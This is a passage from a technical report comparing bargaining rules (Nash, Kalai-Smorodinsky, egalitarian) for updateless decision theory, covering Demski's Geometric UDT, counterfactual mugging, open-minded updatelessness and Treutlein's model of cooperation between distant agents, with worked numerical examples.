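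| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own universe | Expected utility | Each hypothesis cares about both universes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | (90, 0) | 45 | (180, 0) | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | (0, 100) | 50 | (0, 200) | 100 |
| Make what the local humans value | (90, 100) | 95 | (90, 100) | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | (0, 0) | 0 | (90, 100) | 95 |

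In the first case, the updateless machine makes whatever the local humans value, so it behaves like a learner. In the second, it makes rainbows everywhere, even with conclusive evidence that humans love puppies. Either universe can produce 90 units of value under the puppy hypothesis or 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't change these amounts.

Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours", a name coined by a colleague who writes as Diffractor. They are possible even if the utility of a world depends only on what is in that world, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy universe might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow universe, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. A utility function that counts puppies in simulations or in mathematical structures is therefore nosy. A utility function that counts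 only local puppies is also nosy if a powerful being creates or destroys those puppies depending on what happens in another universe.

At even odds, a hypothesis changes what the machine makes in the other universe only if it is very nosy. If each hypothesis values the other universe at a fraction k of its own, rainbows in the puppy universe are worth 100 × k under the rainbow hypothesis, and the machine makes them there only if k is above 0.9. This threshold falls quickly as the puppy hypothesis becomes less likely. If the puppy hypothesis starts at 10%, a k above 0.1 is enough.

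### Nash bargaining from an updateful fallback

Demski considers giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but rejects this because human values may well be nosy. Geometric UDT (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) has the hypotheses bargain instead:

1. Divide the agent's prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Each is a party.
2. Work out the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would follow. This is the fallback. One version picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it, so a hypothesis gains control as the evidence for it grows.
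3. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis below the fallback, choose the policy π that maximises the product of the gains, Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π₀)]. Here E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the utility that policy π is expected to give if Hᵢ is true.
4. Optionally, raise each gain to the power of that hypothesis's probability. This makes the result depend less on how the agent divided its prior.

The fallback guarantees that humans who love puppies do at least as well as they would have done with an updateful machine.

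In the nosy version of the example, the updateful machine makes whatever the local humans value, which gives a fallback of (90, 100). This point is on the frontier, a straight line from (180, 0) to (0, 200). Neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so any rule that respects the fallback selects it. The example supports the guarantee but is not evidence for or against maximising a product.

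To compare the rules, we need a case with gains from trade. Suppose both hypotheses are still fully nosy, but the universes differ in what they are good for:

| | Value of filling it with puppies | Value of filling it with rainbows |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow universe | 100 | 110 |
| Puppy universe | 60 | 120 |

An ordinary updateless machine again makes only rainbows, which gives (0, 230). The updateful machine gives (60, 110). Puppies do better in the rainbow universe and rainbows in the puppy universe, so both hypotheses gain relative to the updateful machine from a complete swap, which gives (100, 120).

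Under the Nash rule, the machine makes rainbows throughout the puppy universe. It makes puppies with probability 84.5% in the rainbow universe and rainbows otherwise, which gives (84.5, 137). KS and the egalitarian rule choose nearly the same mixture. Changing the fallback matters much more than changing the rule:

| Fallback | Nash | KS | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updateful policy: (60, 110) | (84.5, 137) | (83.5, 138.2) | (85.7, 135.7) |
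| A coin toss between all puppies and all rainbows: (80, 115) | (92.3, 128.5) | (91.7, 129.1) | (92.9, 127.9) |
| Nothing: (0, 0) | (100, 120) | (90.6, 130.3) | (106.7, 106.7) |
| The ordinary updateless policy: (0, 230) | (0, 230) | (0, 230) | (0, 230) |

With the updateful fallback, the three rules differ by at most 2.5 units for either hypothesis. The differences are small because the fallback leaves little to bargain over and the two hypotheses have similar amounts to gain. The rules differ more when the fallback is nothing, but few people who want a machine to respect evidence would choose that fallback. With the updateful fallback as a minimum, even the utilitarian rule gives (60, 164), so the puppy hypothesis gets at least what the updateful machine would have given it.

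Demski says the choice of Nash was "mostly out of habit" and that other options deserve consideration. With these numbers, an agent that adopts the updateful fallback doesn't need a strong reason to prefer one of the three bargaining rules.

The variant also shows that a small change of prior can lead to a large change of policy. An agent that replaces the honest 50% probability of the puppy hypothesis with the "fair" prior of 52.4% maximises expected utility with any mixture of the complete swap and the rainbow-only policy. But if it adopted the fair prior and discarded the bargain, it would be indifferent between (84.5, 137) and (0, 230), so the prior alone doesn't guarantee any utility under the puppy hypothesis.

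### Objections to Geometric UDT

A reader objected that making only rainbows is the right answer in the nosy case. If the utility under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which universe the agent is in, the agent has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski agrees if "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" best describes what the agent wants. The proposal is for an agent that can't yet state its true values and has 50% credence in each possibility. Demski argues that such an agent should look for guarantees that hold whatever its true values are, much as a statistician may want an estimator that works whatever the true frequency is.

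Demski puts the point more strongly, saying we know Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. That is true compared with the updateful policy but false compared with making only rainbows, which in Demski's example gives an agent that truly values rainbows 200 instead of 100. The proposal is therefore a form of insurance that gives up value if the rainbow hypothesis is true, and someone who trusts the even odds and the common scale has no reason to want it. In an earlier draft reply, posted along with the final one, Demski comes close to conceding this by saying that wanting a machine to tie its values to ours relies on an assumption that our values aren't nosy.

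Another reader proposed a simpler repair, which is to give the machine local preferences, so that it tries to match the values it observes in its own universe. This removes the problem if human values are local. If they aren't, the machine misses trades like the swap, where each hypothesis gains from what happens in the other universe. Treating local values as nosy also does harm. If the puppy lovers turn out to care only about their own universe, the Nash plan gives them only rainbows. An agent unsure how nosy its values are should therefore include the local and nosy versions as separate parties.

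#### Opposed hypotheses

Demski raises a more technical problem. Suppose we add two hypotheses with exactly opposite utility functions. Neither can rise above the fallback without pushing the other below it, so both gains are zero under every acceptable policy. The whole product is then zero too, even if a third hypothesis could gain a great deal without making the others worse off. The rule therefore ranks that improvement equal to the fallback.

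A simple fix for exact opposites is to compute the Nash product only over parties that can gain, as Treutlein does in a model of cooperation between distant agents. The other parties keep their fallback utilities. KS needs the same convention, since a party that can't gain has no share to equalise. The egalitarian rule would accept the improvement if it used leximin.

Hypotheses that are almost exactly opposed are a harder case for the Nash rule. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about outcomes worth 100 to each, but a compromise project could give both a gain of 0.001. The agent can also spend money on a third hypothesis's project, which is worth 1 to that hypothesis. If t is the fraction spent on the third hypothesis, the product of the three gains is proportional to t(1 − t)², which is largest at t = 1/3, so two thirds of the money goes to the compromise. If the compromise produced no gain,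 the third hypothesis would get everything. A negligible change in the values therefore moves most of the budget, because the Nash rule depends only on the relative sizes of gains.

If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback under some hypotheses without doing worse under others. Demski expects this to be common when the hypotheses come from machine learning, and suggests protecting only a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values. Hypotheses outside the coalition would lose this protection, so the agent again needs probabilities to decide which ones to leave out.

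#### Probability weights

The probability exponents give likelier hypotheses more influence on the score. Doubling the gain of a 90% hypothesis multiplies the score by 2^0.9, or 1.87, while doubling the gain of a 10% hypothesis multiplies it by 2^0.1, or 1.07. One reader doubted the exponents because a gain below 1 gets larger when raised to a small power, which seems to favour unlikely hypotheses. This objection fails because neither multiplier depends on whether the gains start above or below 1.

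A more reasonable worry is that the probabilities already affect the fallback, so the exponents count them twice. This worry is more serious when the evidence is weak, because the fallback is then based on probabilities close to the prior. In the puppies-and-rainbows problem, by contrast, the machine soon learns which universe it is in, so the updateful policy is the same whatever the prior was. The prior then affects the result only through the exponents. If the puppy hypothesis had started at 10%, the weighted Nash rule would have given (64.9, 158.6) in the variant.

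### Bargaining between branches

Demski's earlier essay, *In defense of open-minded UDT*, applies the Nash product to a different problem, the counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the plan's expected gain far exceeds its expected cost.

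In the essay's version, Omega returns repeatedly but always uses the result of the same toss. After a hundred weeks of paying to benefit a "heads" world that never happened, many people would want to stop. Standard updatelessness gives them no reason to stop, because a trade that is worth making once is worth making every time.

Suppose Omega comes five times and the agent starts with $500. The two branches bargain, and each has nothing if they fail to agree:

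| Times the agent pays on tails | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

An agent using the Nash solution pays twice, as does one using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it can't use lotteries. Under the egalitarian rule the agent never pays, and under the utilitarian rule it pays all five times. These results differ much more than in the puppy example because the agent has little to give in the tails branch and a great deal to gain in the heads branch.

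A reader replied that paying twice doesn't avoid the conflict between learning from evidence and keeping to a plan, since the agent still has to choose one on each visit. Demski answered that an agent facing many such decisions can get some of the benefits of both.

The result depends on the fallback. The essay assumes that both branches have nothing without an agreement, but an updateful agent would refuse Omega and keep its $500. With that as the fallback, the tails branch can only lose by agreeing to pay, so an agent following any of the bargaining rules never pays. Geometric UDT uses this fallback, so an agent following it refuses every time if heads and tails are separate parties. If they belong to one hypothesis, the agent pays every time, because Geometric UDT averages within a hypothesis. An agent that uses Geometric UDT and wants to accept counterfactual muggings therefore has to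 put heads and tails in the same hypothesis.

The fallback also gives unlikely hypotheses a veto. The earlier essay describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents for behaving as updateful agents would on Earth. An ordinary updateless agent that gives this world a large enough probability will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth to earn those rewards. The essay raises the possibility that a fair prior could limit such "greedy" branches. But if Lizard World is a party to Geometric UDT, the fallback is exactly the policy the lizards want, and any departure from it makes that hypothesis worse off. Probability exponents don't help, because no hypothesis may be left below the fallback, however unlikely it is, so the agent has to exclude Lizard World before the bargaining starts.

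#### Hypotheses that arrive late

An agent can't bargain on behalf of a hypothesis it hasn't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call an agent closed-minded if it ignores new possibilities and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent uses its present understanding to work out what prior it should have had at the start. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

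Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and a predictor each either swerve or dare. The predictor foresees Alice's policy. If she is committed to daring, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If the predictor dares, she gets −1 for swerving and −10 for daring. Alice therefore commits to dare. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever she does. If she now thinks the crazy type should have had a prior probability of 50%, the expected value is −5 for her commitment and −1 for a policy of swerving, so the open-minded Alice swerves.

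A normal predictor can exploit this by daring, which makes her think of the crazy type and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its policy only when doing so can't leave it open to exploitation, but they think this version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. They prefer the open-minded agent that follows the policy it currently thinks is best.

Geometric UDT is meant to make some of these ideas explicit, but its formula starts from a prior that the agent has already divided into hypotheses. To include a new moral theory, an open-minded agent would have to rerun the bargain as though the theory had been included from the start. This addresses the complaint that theories considered late get nothing, but it gives anyone who can introduce the agent to new ideas some influence over its policy. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded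 about values as well as facts.

### Cooperation between distant agents

The distant agents in Treutlein's model have a reason to cooperate, but they can't discuss terms, so each has to work out the same compromise alone.

#### Why everyone must use the same weights

Treutlein assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from the separate parts of the universe. This excludes, for example, someone who cares about average happiness everywhere. When the frontiers are smooth, the agents can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Otherwise, some agents give up utility for others at different rates, and they could all gain by adjusting in opposite directions.

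Alice and Bob's trade from the start of the report is an example. At the Nash point, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals. Both are maximising Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's, so both stop spending on Bob at the same point. If Alice instead spent only 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spent about 2.7, Alice would get the same total, but Bob's utility would fall by about 0.11 because he has diminishing returns. If the frontiers have corners, slightly different weights can still lead to an efficient outcome.

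This is another form of the weighted-sum default, and it again doesn't specify the weights. One proposal is to set them by normalising the utility functions, for instance by giving each the same variance across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that, under strong assumptions about ignorance, equalising the variance gives every party equal influence.

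Treutlein objects that maximising a normalised sum can leave an agent worse off than not cooperating. Suppose two agents can reach only the outcomes (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and get (0, 0) if each pursues its own goals. If the four outcomes are equally likely, both utilities have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative weight. The sum is highest at (−1, 3), where the first agent does worse than at (0, 0), so it won't take part. The Nash, KS and egalitarian rules all select (0, 0).

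The objection is strong when the parties are free to stay out, but weaker for hypotheses inside one agent, because they can't leave. One could also keep the normalised sum and exclude outcomes below the fallback, so the example shows the need for a fallback more than a fault in adding utilities.

#### Nash as a focal point

Treutlein argues for the Nash bargaining solution on the grounds that it could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. It follows from simple, plausible axioms, which makes it more likely to occur to reasoners elsewhere.

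Besides IIA, Treutlein finds Terje Lensberg's axiom of multilateral stability very appealing. It requires that if some parties to an agreement fix their utilities and the rest renegotiate, the rest reach the same result as before. The Nash solution satisfies this because the fixed parties contribute only a constant factor to the product it maximizes. It is the only solution that satisfies the axiom together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment of the parties. The axiom suits agents who can't be sure exactly who else is bargaining.

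Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. When two parties take turns making offers, and there is a small chance after each rejection that talks break down, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance goes to zero. Treutlein hopes that bargaining without contact would have similar results. Google Scholar searches also found over ten times as many papers on such models for Nash as for KS. Treutlein admits that this may be partly because Nash is more famous and his solution came first. The solution's popularity on Earth is weak evidence about distant civilisations, and the simplicity of its formula is a better argument for it.

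Equilibrium theory doesn't help to choose a rule. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. Any outcome at least as good for everyone as the ordinary equilibrium qualifies. If that equilibrium is the fallback, the Nash, KS and egalitarian outcomes all qualify, so the choice among them has to rest on the focal-point argument.

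#### What counts against KS

One of Treutlein's arguments against KS concerns agents who share a goal. Players 1 and 2 have the same utility function and player 3 has a different one. Without a deal, they get 2, 2 and 1, and cooperation creates one more unit to divide between the two goals. KS splits it equally, which gives (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). Nash maximizes the product of the three players' gains, so the gain shared by players 1 and 2 counts twice, and the result is (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein thinks KS is wrong here because two of the three players get only half of the surplus.

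The same property counted in favour of KS when the parties were copies of a possible world, because an agent doesn't want its choice to depend on how finely it divides its own uncertainty. But two people who want something have a stronger claim than one. Treutlein's version for agents who are unsure of each other's values uses the probability of each type as an exponent, so a type has more influence when more agents are expected to belong to it.

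Treutlein also points out that the axioms for KS with many parties look contrived, which makes KS a less likely focal point, and rejects the idea that a party with a better ideal point deserves more.

#### Armstrong's solution

In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong proposed another rule, relative utilitarianism with each party's zero set at the fallback. An earlier project at the Future of Humanity Institute had looked for a single way to settle negotiations or merge moral theories. It concluded that everyone should maximise one weighted sum, but found problems with every way of choosing the weights.

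Armstrong's solution doesn't guarantee everyone a gain if the ideal point includes outcomes that leave other parties below their fallbacks. In the running example, suppose the fallback is the status quo, worth (2, 4), and the ideal point is (12, 5). The shares sum to 0.4 for hedging and 0.8 for specialising for B, so the rule selects specialising for B, and A falls from 2 to 0.

Armstrong favours a sum because it gives agents higher expected utility before they know the details of the bargain. Treutlein replies that Nash and KS also maximise some weighted sum, and that choosing the weights after looking at the whole frontier has no obvious disadvantage. But there can be a disadvantage for an agent facing many different bargains, since Pivato shows that relative utilitarianism can do better on average. However, that result requires restrictive assumptions about the stakes, and agents in unknown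 parts of the universe can hardly check them.

#### Groups that would rather leave

Treutlein finds a problem that affects Nash as well. Suppose three agents get 3 each without cooperating. Agents 1 and 2 can help each other and can also help agent 3, who can do little for them. Agents 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Nash gives them 4.33 each and gives agent 3 5.67, so agents 1 and 2 would do better to leave agent 3 out. KS also gives them less than 5, and the egalitarian rule gives everyone 4.6.

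Changing the rule isn't always enough. In another example, three agents get (5, 5, 15) by acting independently, but agents 1 and 2 can secure 8 each by working together, which leaves agent 3 with 5. No feasible agreement gives the first two at least 8 and the third at least 15. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using independent action as the fallback, and suggests setting each agent's fallback to what it could get if the others formed groups in the way least favourable to it, without making threats. This argument doesn't apply to Geometric UDT, because an agent's own hypotheses can't form breakaway groups.

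The beliefs of the agents also limit how much any of these choices matter. In Treutlein's symmetric examples there are two types of agent, and each type may think its own type is more common. Since the types are in the same position, Nash, KS and the egalitarian rule agree. The gain over acting alone depends on the probability that each type gives to the other:

| Probability given to the other type | Gain with square-root returns to resources | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
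|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, agents who are 90% sure that the others share their values have almost nothing to divide, so it hardly matters which bargaining rule they use.

### What a defence of the other rules would need

No one seems to have developed a defence of KS or the egalitarian rule for updateless agents, or for agents cooperating across worlds. Demski allows for other rules but doesn't argue for one, and Treutlein discusses KS mainly to explain why Nash is preferable. Nash has slightly more support, since Garrabrant's argument that potential selves own shares of the agent also favours it. A defender of the egalitarian rule could use Myerson's theorem about early choice, but would still have to find a common unit.

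Demski mentions possibly treating uncertainty about values as Knightian, meaning that the agent can't put exact probabilities on it. Such an agent might judge each policy by its lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. Some of the work on decisions under ignorance would then apply, but several gaps remain.

The range of probabilities has to be wide enough to change the agent's choice. In Demski's nosy example, making only rainbows and making only puppies are equally good when the puppy hypothesis has a probability of 52.6%. If the agent's range is 48% to 52%, the cautious choice is still to make only rainbows. If it is 40% to 60%, the agent divides its efforts so that each hypothesis gets 94.7. A defender would need a reason for including 52.6% in the range beyond a general feeling of uncertainty.

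The defender also has to say what the agent should be cautious about. Giving each hypothesis 94.7 leaves the rainbow hypothesis below the 100 it gets from the updateful fallback. In the variant with gains from trade, an agent without any probabilities would choose (106.7, 106.7), which leaves the rainbow hypothesis below its fallback of 110. The agent reaches the egalitarian rule or KS only if it is cautious about gains or shares instead of total utility, and neither kind of caution follows from not knowing the probabilities.

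Finally, the agent would still have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and without probabilities it has no principled way to exclude Lizard World.
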